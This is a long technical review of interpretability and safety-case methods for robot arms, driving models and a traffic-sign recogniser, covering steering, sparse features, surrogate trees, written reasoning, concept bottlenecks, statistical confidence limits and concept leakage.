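In ten simulated tasks, the "fast" groups moved the end of the arm 28% further on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest steps, but "high" and "fast" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm followed the unmodified model while the researchers recorded what the modified versions would have done. Häon and colleagues warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that the same vector can have different effects in different tasks, so activating "slow" when somebody approaches the warehouse arm would be a poor substitute for a stop.

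Steering can improve a robot's success rate without using any human-readable concepts, so the improvement is no evidence that engineers understand what they changed. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a robot's internal activity in successful and failed attempts, then shifted it towards the pattern seen in the successful ones. The average success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots, although none of the directions had a human-readable name.

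Another way to find concepts is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) gave a feature a name such as "gripper closing next" only if the name fitted almost every time the feature was active. They then checked the name on new attempts. This check matters because, by their account, an earlier study found that most features respond only to particular episodes or scenes. They argue that this result depended on how the earlier researchers trained the autoencoder and chose the names.

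They also fixed features at high values to test how they influenced the action. In simulations with OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. With another model, π0.5, fixing a feature named for movement in one direction had the opposite effect, reducing the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name accurately described when the feature was active, but an engineer who activated a feature named "moving away from the person" in such a model might drive the arm towards the person.

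Ahmed and colleagues' features were better at detecting failures than at explaining them. On a real arm that placed a pot and a lid on a stove, their best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. When a language model turned the feature records into explanations, they gave the correct failure type for 3 of the 8 scorable stove failures and 15 of 48 simulated ones. The detection result would be a promising start for the warehouse arm's monitoring claim, but the explanations fall far short of the diagnosis claim, which required 9 correct answers in 10.

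Neither a probe nor a named feature can establish the arm's decision claim or no-bypass claim. Even if activating "person within reach" stops the arm in every trial, other activity could still start it in an untested situation. Engineers can measure how often the probe misses people, but that rate doesn't limit how often the arm moves near them.

### Simple surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, that engineers train to reproduce the decisions of a complex one. Running the surrogate beside the original leaves performance unchanged, but it explains the original only to the extent that their decisions match.

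A decision tree can have high overall agreement with a network and still disagree with it often in the cases that matter. Suppose a tree agrees with the arm's network on 9,980 of 10,000 recorded decisions, or 99.8%, and a person was within reach in 200 of them. All 20 disagreements could be among those 200, which would make the agreement near people only 90%. A proof that the tree never starts the arm near a person would then not show that the network never does.

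Engineers can avoid this problem by letting the simple model make the decisions. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that performs kitchen tasks. A fixed image network turns each picture into 512 numbers, and a trained layer converts these into concepts such as "bread inside microwave". A decision tree then compares one concept at a time with a threshold until it reaches a skill, such as closing the microwave door, which a separate controller carries out. The tree learned from expert decisions rather than from another network, so the system is a bottleneck with a readable decision part.

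A large vision-language model supplied the concept labels for training but played no part in operation. Wen and colleagues trained the system on five demonstrations of each task and measured how much of the task it completed before its first wrong choice. When the tree could also use concepts from the previous step, the results were:

| Task | ConceptTree | Vision-language model choosing skills directly |
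|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 95% | 43% |
| Heating bread | 85% | 68% |
| Preparing a cola | 95% | 20% |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 5% |

Brewing coffee takes 11 skills, so 37% means that the robot made about four correct choices before its first mistake. Wen and colleagues replaced each wrong choice with the right skill to continue the test. The results therefore measure the robot's decisions, and it might have completed fewer tasks without these corrections. The figures also don't show how much worse the tree performs, if at all, than a black-box network trained on the same demonstrations.

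Tracing a mistake was easy. In one case, the tree's output was to open the door even though the bread was already in the microwave. The value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the branch for bread that is still outside. Setting the value to 1.0 produced the right action.

If the warehouse arm used such a tree, a similar threshold could be dangerous. With c1 at 0.555, the status line would show "yes" because it switches at 0.5, but the tree would treat the cell as empty and start a lift. The team should use the same threshold for both. Timing is also a problem because the tree chooses a skill only after the previous one ends. If it chooses "lift box" in an empty cell and the lift takes four seconds, it can't respond to a person who arrives after one second until the lift ends three seconds later. Inspecting the tree would support a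 claim about which skill the arm starts, but keeping the arm still whenever somebody is near would require the same presence check inside the controller.

### Written reasoning

Some VLAs write a short text before or alongside the action. For the arm, the model might write "A person is kneeling by the pallet, so wait" and then output motor commands. The text seems to be a direct answer to an investigator's question, but its effect on the motors depends on the connections inside the model.

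Alpamayo-R1 is a driving model of this type. It processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning word by word, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. Each part of the sequence depends on everything before it, so the path can depend on the reasoning but also directly on the images and recent motion, which form a large side channel. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two driving VLAs and found that contradictory reasoning barely changed the path.

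Written reasoning can still improve performance. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. On the road, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. Longer reasoning takes more time, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) stresses that these models must work within the vehicle's limits on computing power and response time.

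*WorkDrive* (2026) describes another driving model of this kind, built for roadworks, which outputs reasoning, one of five steering intentions such as "steer left", and a path. The fixed list helps a safety case because an assessor can compare "steer left" with the path, whereas a sentence about being cautious is not clearly true or false. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA opened for commercial use in August 2026, also outputs paths, reasoning and driving intentions, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. In December, NVIDIA (2026) described how to use Alpamayo for robot navigation.

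The reasoning text isn't always available when the vehicle is moving. *CoT4AD* (Wang, Yu and Tang, 2025) trained a driving model with explicit reasoning steps but kept the reasoning implicit during driving, which leaves no text for an investigator to read. NVIDIA also mentions AdaThinkDrive, which reasons in text only when the situation calls for it. A monitor that depends on the text would need a backup for the rest of the time.

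Training data can weaken the explanations too. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), vision-language models produce the training labels by inferring the most plausible reason for each recorded manoeuvre. If a driver slowed down for a lorry, the label might mention a nearby pedestrian instead. A model that reproduces such labels perfectly would learn to give plausible reasons, not necessarily the real ones.

Training rewards both Alpamayo-R1 and WorkDrive's model for consistency between their reasoning and their actions, which increased consistency by 37% in Alpamayo-R1. Consistency is useful for monitoring because a mismatch, such as the text "wait" next to a command to lift, is a clear reason to stop the arm. But a model can also become consistent by adapting its text to the action it was going to take anyway. For example, if the arm stops because of a shadow but the text gives a person as the reason, the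 text is consistent with the action even though the reason is false.

A team could convert the arm's text into a yes-or-no answer about people and measure how often that answer is wrong. To support the decision and no-bypass claims, the team would also have to cut the direct connection between the picture and the action. The text would then have to contain all the information the arm needs to lift a box, including exact positions.

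### A choice for the warehouse arm

If the network has to protect people by itself, a separate person detector with a readable rule is the easiest design to defend. The team can still use a VLA to handle the boxes, as long as its commands pass through that rule. Let v be the VLA's command, and let s be 1 when the detector finds somebody within 2.0 metres and 0 otherwise. The motors receive

u = (1 − s) × v.

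When s is 1, u is zero whatever the VLA computes, even if its reasoning is false or its features are misnamed. The no-bypass claim then only has to cover the connection between the VLA and the motors, and a zero command has to keep the arm still. The detector's miss rate is still the hard part. If testing can't show that it is low enough, the team has to return to the laser scanner.

| Design | Connection to the action | Performance in the studies | Claims within reach | Main concern for the arm |
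|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | On the path, if there is no side channel | From slightly better to clearly worse; under 1% change for Kenny and colleagues | All six | Soft values may carry more than their names suggest |
| Modular system | On the path | 97.66% of traffic signs correct for Heidemann and colleagues; cost against an end-to-end network not measured | All six | The message may leave out a hand or a forearm |
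| Probes and sparse features | Read from the network without changing it | No cost to the robot's performance | Traceability, monitoring and perhaps diagnosis | The arm can start while the probe reports a person |
| Surrogate beside the original | Off the path | No cost to the robot's performance | Traceability and limited diagnosis | The two may disagree when somebody is near |
| Simple model that makes the decisions | On the path for choosing skills | Better than a general vision-language model on four kitchen tasks | All six for the choice of skill | Someone may arrive while a skill is running |
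| Written reasoning | Before or beside the action, usually with a side channel | Up to 12% more accurate planning for Alpamayo-R1 | Monitoring and diagnosis, if tests show that the text is reliable | The text may give a plausible but false reason |

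## Testing the concepts: a traffic sign recogniser with numbers

A team that chooses a concept bottleneck still has to show that the model predicts its concepts correctly often enough. Costa de Araujo and colleagues tried this on German traffic signs and used the results in a GSN safety argument built on Burton and Herd's five goals. Their figures show that engineers can check the decision part of such a system completely, but that a test set of more than 12,000 images can prove little about one important sign.

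### From one requirement to six

The recogniser is part of a construction zone assistant for motorways. When it identifies a roadwork sign, the assistant prompts the driver to take over. Missing a sign is the dangerous mistake because the driver then gets no prompt, whereas a false detection only causes an unnecessary handover.

The recogniser distinguishes 43 kinds of sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues described them with 43 concepts (the equal numbers are a coincidence) in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. For example, a roadwork sign is a white triangle with a red border and a construction symbol. The concept predictor is a large pretrained image network that outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. A cut-off at 0.5 converts these values into hard concepts, from which a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons predicts a label such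 as "roadwork". The researchers trained the two networks sequentially.

They started with the requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, they could refine it into two measurable requirements, a minimum recall (the share of roadwork signs that the network labels as roadwork) and a minimum precision (the share of its "roadwork" labels that are right). With the bottleneck, they could add four more, which set a minimum recall for the concept predictor on each of "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction symbol" in pictures of roadwork signs.

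Costa de Araujo and colleagues left the thresholds open, and they need to be chosen carefully. Suppose all the thresholds are 99% and the test set has 480 roadwork pictures. The recogniser may miss each of the four concepts in four pictures. If these are different pictures for each concept, 16 pictures have a missing concept, and recall for the label could be as low as 96.7% even though every concept passed. To guarantee 99% for the label, the team could allow only one miss per concept.

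The four concept requirements also leave out the other 39 concepts. A picture with all four correct concepts and a false "pedestrian" symbol would meet them, but the decision part might label it as a pedestrian sign. The researchers mention that a roadwork sign has no number and that measuring such absences can be useful. A safety case should make this a requirement, for example by setting a maximum rate of false symbols in roadwork pictures.

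The bottleneck was less accurate than an ordinary network. The researchers trained each 50 times from different random starting values, and the bottleneck averaged 97.34% accuracy, against 99.06% for the ordinary network. On the 12,630 test pictures, that is about 336 mistakes instead of 119. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), which presents the dataset, reports an average human accuracy of 98.84% on the same pictures.

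Recall averaged over the 43 kinds of sign fell further, from 98.63% to 95.72%, which suggests that it fell most for rare signs. The bottleneck's recall for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower on average, or roughly ten more missed pictures per run. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss to the hard concepts and a lack of fine-tuning. Under AMLAS, the developers would have to explain in their log why this loss is acceptable.

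### The table of right and wrong concepts

For one trained model, the researchers sorted the test pictures by whether the label was right and whether all 43 concepts were right. A picture with even one wrong concept went in the second column.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 | 12,345 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 | 285 |
| Total | 12,288 | 342 | 12,630 |

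The label was right in 12,345 of 12,630 pictures, or 97.74%. The table probably describes a run other than the best one, because this figure is neither the average accuracy of the 50 runs nor the best run's 98.15%. At least one concept was wrong in 342 pictures (2.71%), and the label was still right in 57 of these, or one in six.

Average concept accuracy would have made the model look much better. The test covered 12,630 pictures with 43 concepts each, or 543,090 concept values. The model made at least one mistake in 342 pictures, or 1 in 37. Even if each of those pictures had seven wrong concepts, the highest number among the paper's examples, 99.6% of all values would be correct.

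*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect with Sudoku boards. The paper's model checks 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, and accepts a board only if it detects no violation. If it gets each rule wrong 1% of the time, independently, it will reject 24% of valid boards. A requirement for a concept layer should therefore limit how often at least one safety-relevant concept is wrong, as well as how often each concept is wrong.

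The 57 pictures with a right label and a wrong concept count as successes but still deserve attention. In one of them, the model correctly identified the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit but reported a red border that wasn't there, perhaps because of the dark background. The decision part may reach the right label despite such a mistake, or it may have learned to use the mistake as a clue, which would be a form of leakage. In either case, an investigator who read the concepts would get a false description of the sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues warn that many such cases would make the model's explanations less trustworthy.

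### Checking the decision part completely

The zero in the table supports the claim that right concepts always give the right label. Engineers can prove this claim without any pictures.

The researchers assigned the concept values to each kind of sign, so every roadwork picture has the same correct list of 43 zeros and ones. There are 43 kinds of sign and therefore only 43 correct lists. An engineer can feed each list into the decision part and compare the output with the right label, which takes less than a second. If all 43 labels are right, the claim holds for every possible picture of these signs, including pictures taken in snow or at night.

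For the proof to work, the 43 lists must all be different, because the decision part can't give two labels to the same list. The decision part must also receive only the zeros and ones, and the engineer must test the version that will run in the car.

This also changes how strong the zero is as evidence. The 12,288 pictures with correct concepts gave the decision part at most 43 different inputs, many of them hundreds of times. If the pictures include every kind of sign at least once, they are a complete check of how the decision part responds to correct concepts and leave no doubt about it, whereas a sample of 12,288 trials would leave some doubt about the next picture.

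Since a wrong label now requires at least one wrong concept,

P(wrong label) ≤ P(at least one wrong concept).

The two sides in the table are 2.26% and 2.71%. As with the warehouse arm, the remaining risk comes from the concept predictor, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues concede is still a black box.

An engineer can also test how the decision part responds to mistakes by changing one concept at a time in each of the 43 correct lists. This gives 1,849 further inputs, which a computer can test almost instantly, and shows every single-concept mistake that changes a label. For the construction zone assistant, the 43 variations of the roadwork list matter most, and one of them explains the best model's only missed roadwork sign.

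### The missed roadwork sign

The best of the 50 bottleneck models misclassified one roadwork picture in the test set. It correctly detected "white", "red border" and "triangular" but not the construction symbol, and the decision part labelled the sign "yield".

Given those concepts, "yield" was the right answer. A yield sign is a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, so its list of concepts is identical to the list for "roadwork" with the symbol missing. Retraining the decision part could not have prevented the mistake, because a decision part that answered "roadwork" here would also give that answer for every correctly detected yield sign.

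Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five plausibility rules that the car could apply to the concepts while driving:

- The model must report exactly one main colour.
- It must report exactly one shape.
- It may report at most one border colour.
- It may report at most three numbers.
- It may report at most three symbols.

The missed sign breaks none of the plausibility rules. It has one main colour, one shape, one border colour, no numbers and no symbols. Any rule that accepts real yield signs has to accept this description too. More generally, plausibility rules can't detect a mistake that turns the description of one real sign into that of another.

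The paper's other examples show the same limitation. The researchers count the wrong concepts in each picture (the Hamming distance) and propose this count as a measure of how severe a failure is. Applying the five rules to their four examples gives the following results:

| Sign in the picture | Label from the model | Wrong concepts | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | None |
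| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | None |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Main colour and shape |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | None |

For the priority road sign, the model reported none of the correct concepts, and the rules flag the empty result. For the ice warning, it reported a round blue sign with an arrow. That is a plausible "keep right" sign, so the result passes every rule even though this picture has the most wrong concepts.

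The count of wrong concepts is useful for finding bad pictures, such as the badly degraded ice warning and the priority road sign partly covered by a shadow. But the count is a poor measure of danger. Two of the examples have a count of one. In one of them the label is right, and in the other the car drives towards a construction zone without alerting the driver. The ice warning has a count of seven but does not affect the handover. A safety case should rank mistakes by what the vehicle would do next and use the count only to look for causes.

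To catch the roadwork mistake, the team could split "triangular" into two concepts, as Heidemann and colleagues did, because a yield sign points down and a roadwork sign points up. The missed sign would then have been described as an upward triangle without a symbol. No such sign exists, so a sixth rule, that every upward triangle must have a symbol, would have caught the mistake without flagging any correctly detected yield signs. Without the split, a rule that every white triangle needs a symbol would raise a false alarm at every yield sign.

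Counting the concepts that differ between each pair of signs would have revealed this weakness before training. A team should look first at pairs that differ by one concept and would be dangerous to confuse.

### What one miss in 480 pictures proves

The missed picture is one of 480 roadwork pictures in the test set, according to the class counts for the same dataset in *Optimized Detection and Classification on GTSRB* (Toshniwal, Loya and colleagues, 2024). The measured miss rate is therefore 1/480, or 0.21%. The true rate could be higher, because a model with a higher miss rate could still miss only one picture in a single test by chance.

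The calculation is simplest for a test without failures. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact figures: 29 trials without a failure are enough to show a rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

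One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of at most one miss in n pictures is about e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74. For 480 pictures, the limit is 4.74/480, or 0.99%. If the pictures were independent, the test would show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 roadwork picture in 100. The measured rate was 1 in 480, about a fifth of the limit.

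But the pictures aren't independent. Stallkamp and colleagues made the dataset from videos recorded while driving, and took 30 pictures of each physical sign as the car approached it. They kept all 30 in the same part of the dataset, so no sign appears in both the training and the test pictures. The 480 roadwork pictures therefore show only 480/30 = 16 signs. If one of these signs is faded or half hidden by a branch, that affects all 30 of its pictures.

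Mistakes do cluster in this way. The best system in the original competition on this dataset got 99.46% of the test pictures right, which leaves about 68 mistakes. A single sign caused more than 15% of them. It was overexposed in about half of its pictures, and its yellow centre had almost disappeared.

Counting signs instead of pictures changes the result considerably, and it forces the team to decide what counts as a failure:

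| Unit and definition of failure | Units | Failures | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture: the model misses it | 480 | 1 | 0.99% |
| Sign: the model misses at least one of its pictures | 16 | 1 | 26% |
| Sign: the model misses most of its pictures | 16 | 0 | 17% |

The last definition is probably closest to what matters on the road. The car sees a sign many times as it approaches, and the assistant could act on the majority of the pictures. The model failed on one picture of one sign but recognised that sign in the other 29, so by this definition it missed none of the 16 signs. But 16 signs are too few to rule out that it would miss one roadwork sign in six. To show a miss rate below 1%, the team would need 299 different roadwork signs without a failure, almost 19 times as many as the test set contains.

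Some engineers would instead use an effective sample size, which lies between the number of signs and the number of pictures. If the results for any two pictures of the same sign have a correlation of 0.3, the 30 pictures of each sign count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3 independent ones, and the 16 signs together give about 49. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against using this number in the formula for zero failures. The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, but two sets of trials with the same average and correlation can have different probabilities of showing no failures. Counting whole signs is more cautious and easier to defend.

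Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, had the same problem when they tested whether a detector of cars in laser scans kept its share of wrong detections below set limits. Frames from the same recording are not independent, so they counted whole recordings instead. Neither of two widely used driving datasets was then large enough to confirm any of the limits. The warehouse arm's log of 2,000 pictures has the same weakness. If its 100 pictures of kneeling people show only five workers, all 10 misses could be of the same person.

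The concept layer helps a little here because signs share concepts. The test set contains 3,510 pictures of 117 different triangular signs. If the model recognised the triangle in all of them, the upper limit on the rate of missed triangles would be about 2.5%, compared with 17% from the 16 roadwork signs alone. This assumes that the triangle is no harder to see on a roadwork sign than on the others. The other signs provide no such evidence for the construction symbol, which appears only on roadwork signs. The evidence is therefore weakest for the concept that distinguishes a roadwork sign from a yield sign. That concept is also difficult to recognise. When the systems in the original competition misread a warning sign, they mostly recognised the triangle and confused the symbol inside it.

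Another reason to distrust the single miss is that the researchers ran all 50 models on the test set and then reported the best results. Suppose a team trains 50 models that each miss 1% of roadwork pictures, and reports the one with the fewest misses. Each model has only a 4.7% chance of missing at most one of 480 independent pictures, but if the models' results are also independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 50 will do so. The effect on the traffic sign model may be smaller, because all 50 models were tested on the same pictures and the researchers may have chosen it for its overall accuracy. A team preparing a safety case should still choose the model using one set of pictures and test it on another that nobody has used before.

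### Wrong labels

All these figures compare the model with its labels, which can be wrong. The concept labels come from a table with a row for each of the 43 signs and a column for each of the 43 concepts. If somebody had forgotten to enter "red border" for roadwork signs, the model would have learned the mistake and passed the test. The table has only 1,849 entries, so two people could check them all in an afternoon.

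A label applied to every picture of one kind of sign can also be wrong about a particular picture, like the label "black wings" for a crow whose wings are out of view. If mud covers the construction symbol, a model that outputs "no symbol" is scored as having missed it, and one that infers the symbol from other clues is scored as having seen it. The team should therefore look at every picture in which the model and the label disagree, which is easy with only 342 of them. Cases in which both are wrong are harder to find because they are scored as correct, so the team should also relabel a random sample of the remaining pictures.

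Concepts that always occur together cause a related problem, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues list among the threats to their results. Only stop signs are octagonal, so a model could report "octagon" when it detects the word "STOP", without having learned the shape. The test set can't reveal this because it contains no octagons without the word. An engineer could paint over the lettering in some of the pictures and check whether the model still reports an octagon.

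Wrong concept labels in training can reduce a model's final accuracy much more than its average concept accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained bottlenecks on bird photographs after randomly reversing some of the concept labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 91.6%, but species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4%, and it fell to 4.0% when 40% were reversed.

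Most of the accuracy loss was in about 23% of the concepts. At 20% noise, their average accuracy was 66.5%, while the other concepts stayed at 99.0%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label were all in the vulnerable group. A test report for a safety case should therefore give the accuracy of each concept separately, even if the average looks good.

Park and colleagues also gave their models the correct value of every concept at test time. The model trained on clean labels then identified 99.8% of the birds, but the one trained with 40% noise identified only 53.1%, because its decision part had learned the wrong relationships. For the traffic signs, checking the 43 lists would reveal such a fault immediately. Random reversals are artificial, though, and real labellers are more likely to repeat the same mistake.

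Labels are also expensive, because each picture needs one for every concept. A vision-language model can write them instead. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested bottlenecks trained on such labels, using three datasets. For some tasks, the automatic labels differed noticeably from those of experts, and the models could reach correct final answers with poor concepts. High accuracy on the final answer is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are good.

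In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined a vision-language model with expert labels and got more accurate concepts than from automatic labels alone, even when experts had labelled only 1% of the pictures. A team with a limited budget could use this method for training and save most of its expert time for the test set, because if the same vision-language model labelled both sets, its mistakes would not show up in the results.

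### Missing concepts and untested conditions

A test can measure only the concepts that somebody thought of. The construction zone assistant has to determine whether a roadwork sign applies to the car's own road, but none of the 43 concepts covers this. A sign on a parallel exit road, or one lying on the back of a maintenance lorry, would get the correct label and correct values for all its concepts, and the assistant would still request an unnecessary handover. A sign that workers have crossed out might not even have correct labels.

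Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that pictures with the right concepts but the wrong label may point to concepts that need a more precise specification. Such pictures could hardly occur in their own experiment. Each of the 43 kinds of sign has its own list of concepts, so a decision part that has learned all the lists will correctly label every picture whose concepts are right, however many useful concepts are missing. These errors are more informative when labellers describe each picture separately, because two pictures with identical concepts can then require different labels.

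Incomplete and doubtful concepts are common in research datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets most often used for concept bottlenecks. Six had noisy labels, five had missing labels, and eight included subjective concepts. They add that it is often unclear whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. Traffic signs are an unusually easy case because they are designed so that drivers can tell them apart by colour, shape and symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect much more difficulty with pedestrians, who have no set list of defining features. "Person within reach" in the warehouse is similarly difficult, because a reflective jacket on a hook and a worker bending over a box can look alike.

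The test pictures also come from a limited range of conditions. Stallkamp and colleagues extracted them from about ten hours of video recorded in Germany during the daytime in March, October and November 2010. A night-time roadwork sign next to a flashing lamp is outside that range. So is a Swedish roadwork sign, whose yellow background would make the "white" concept wrong.

The researchers discarded any sign with fewer than 30 pictures, which at 25 pictures a second means any sign in view for less than 1.2 seconds. A car at 120 kilometres per hour covers 40 metres in that time, so the dataset may leave out some of the signs that are hardest to recognise at motorway speed, where the construction zone assistant is supposed to work. The researchers also removed every kind of sign with fewer than nine examples, which helped reduce the original 70 kinds to 43. The recogniser has no label for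 the other 27, so it has to give those signs a wrong label.

If the test set contains every relevant condition but in the wrong proportions, engineers can reweight the results, as in the example of the kneeling workers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes doing this. Reweighting doesn't work for a condition with no test pictures. Suppose the recogniser encounters 30% of roadwork signs at night, and misses 0.2% of those it encounters by day. Without any night-time tests, its overall miss rate could be anywhere between 0.14% and 30.14%.

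Results from one condition can't replace missing results from another. Patel and Jung set their car detector to reject detections above an uncertainty cut-off, chosen to keep the share of wrong detections below a limit in clear weather. With the same cut-off in rain, the share exceeded the limit when they counted individual frames. A standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not decline in rain, so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the problem. They conclude that meeting a target in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test there.

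For the roadwork requirement, the team would have to collect enough different signs at night, in rain and at motorway speed, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). Zero misses on 299 signs in each of the three conditions, 897 signs in total, would show a miss rate below 1% for each. If the team collected only 299 signs in total, a third from each condition, it could claim a miss rate below 1% only for that mixture. For rain alone, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 3%.

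## Testing whether the actions depend on the concepts

A network can report every concept correctly and still base its actions on other information. Concept tests compare the reported values with the world, but they don't show how the decision part uses those values or what else influences the motors. Engineers need different tests for leakage, where a concept's value carries other information, and for side channels, where information bypasses the concept layer.

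### Leakage in a value of 0.51 or 0.58

Suppose the developers of the warehouse arm train its two parts jointly on recordings from two cells. One cell has a grey floor and a fence, so the arm kept working while people stood nearby. The other has a yellow floor and no fence, and there the arm stopped for people. The network has a soft concept "person present" but no concept for the fence. After training, it produces these values:

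| Scene | True concept | Predicted value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey floor, nobody there | No | 0.05 | Move |
| Yellow floor, nobody there | No | 0.05 | Move |
| Grey floor, person behind the fence | Yes | 0.51 | Move |
| Yellow floor, person near the arm | Yes | 0.58 | Stay still |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept is right every time. But the decision part has learned to stop the arm only above 0.55, so the action also depends on the floor colour. If the operator repaints the yellow floor grey, a person next to the arm will produce a value of 0.51, so the status line will show "yes" but the arm will move.

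Information theory provides an exact definition of leakage. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the action y, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces that uncertainty. According to Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, a concept leaks information about the output if its predicted value ĉ is more informative than its true value c:

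I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y).

If the four scenes are equally common, the arm stays still a quarter of the time and H(y) is 0.81 bits. A true value of "no" determines the action, but "yes" leaves the two actions equally likely, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The true concept therefore provides 0.31 bits of information about the action. The predicted value determines the action and provides all 0.81 bits, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. Parisini and colleagues divide the leakage by H(y), which gives a score of 0.62 here, and average the scores over all concepts. They use a similar score for information that concepts leak about each other.

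Their experiments confirm that high accuracy does not rule out leakage. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, two bottleneck models both predicted the concepts and the final label with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model was as accurate as a decision part trained on the true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model also had a clearly higher leakage score. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between the leakage score and this accuracy gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

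A team can also estimate leakage with two ordinary classifiers, as Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) do in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. One classifier predicts the output from the true concepts alone, and the other also receives the predicted values. The estimated leakage is the drop in average prediction error, measured in bits, from the first classifier to the second. On artificial data, the estimate fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in, although it was sometimes negative for small datasets, which is impossible for a true amount of information. In a related test, Debole and colleagues take the concepts that should be least relevant to the output and check whether their predicted values predict it better than their true values do.

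All these scores are averages, so they can miss a rare hazard. Suppose a person on a grey floor appeared in only one training picture in 10,000, and the other scenes were about as common as before. The leakage would be roughly 0.001 bits, too little for any of these methods to detect reliably, but the arm would still move whenever a person produced a value of 0.51. A low score therefore can't establish the decision claim, although a high score is a good reason to reject a model.

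The measures are more useful for finding the causes of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons after they removed concepts that the task needed. In the example, the missing concept is the fence. They also found more in 7 of 9 comparisons when the decision part was too simple for the task. A one-line formula is easy to check, but if the correct rule doesn't fit on one line, joint training may push the rest of it into the concept values.

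### Why a bottleneck may let everything through

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards the network if each designated value is enough to recover its concept but doesn't penalise any other information the value contains. In principle, a single value could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

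They also object to the usual way of overwriting a concept. Inside many networks, the concept's value is an unbounded number z, which a function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite z, so engineers commonly set z to the 95th percentile of its observed values for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". But if z also encodes the floor colour, overwriting it with any value changes the floor information too.

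Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty during training. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls z towards 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false, whatever else is in the picture. On the usual sigmoid curve, a z of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. The values 0.51 and 0.58 would both move towards 0.95, so they could carry less information about the floor colour. Training balances this penalty against other objectives, so the team still has to measure how much of that information remains.

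### When leakage is acceptable

Some leakage may be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. In this account, leakage is "benign" if it supplies information missing from the concepts and if overwriting a concept changes only that concept's part of the representation.

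Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck without leakage identified 47.61% of the birds. A second model, whose decision part also received 500 unnamed inputs, identified 73.31% with almost the same concept accuracy. It responded well to corrections because its training added a penalty for wrong answers given after every concept had been set to its true value. For each species, the second model's five most influential inputs included on average 4.31 of the five concepts that mattered most in the first model. Two training runs of the first model shared 4.45 of their top five concepts.

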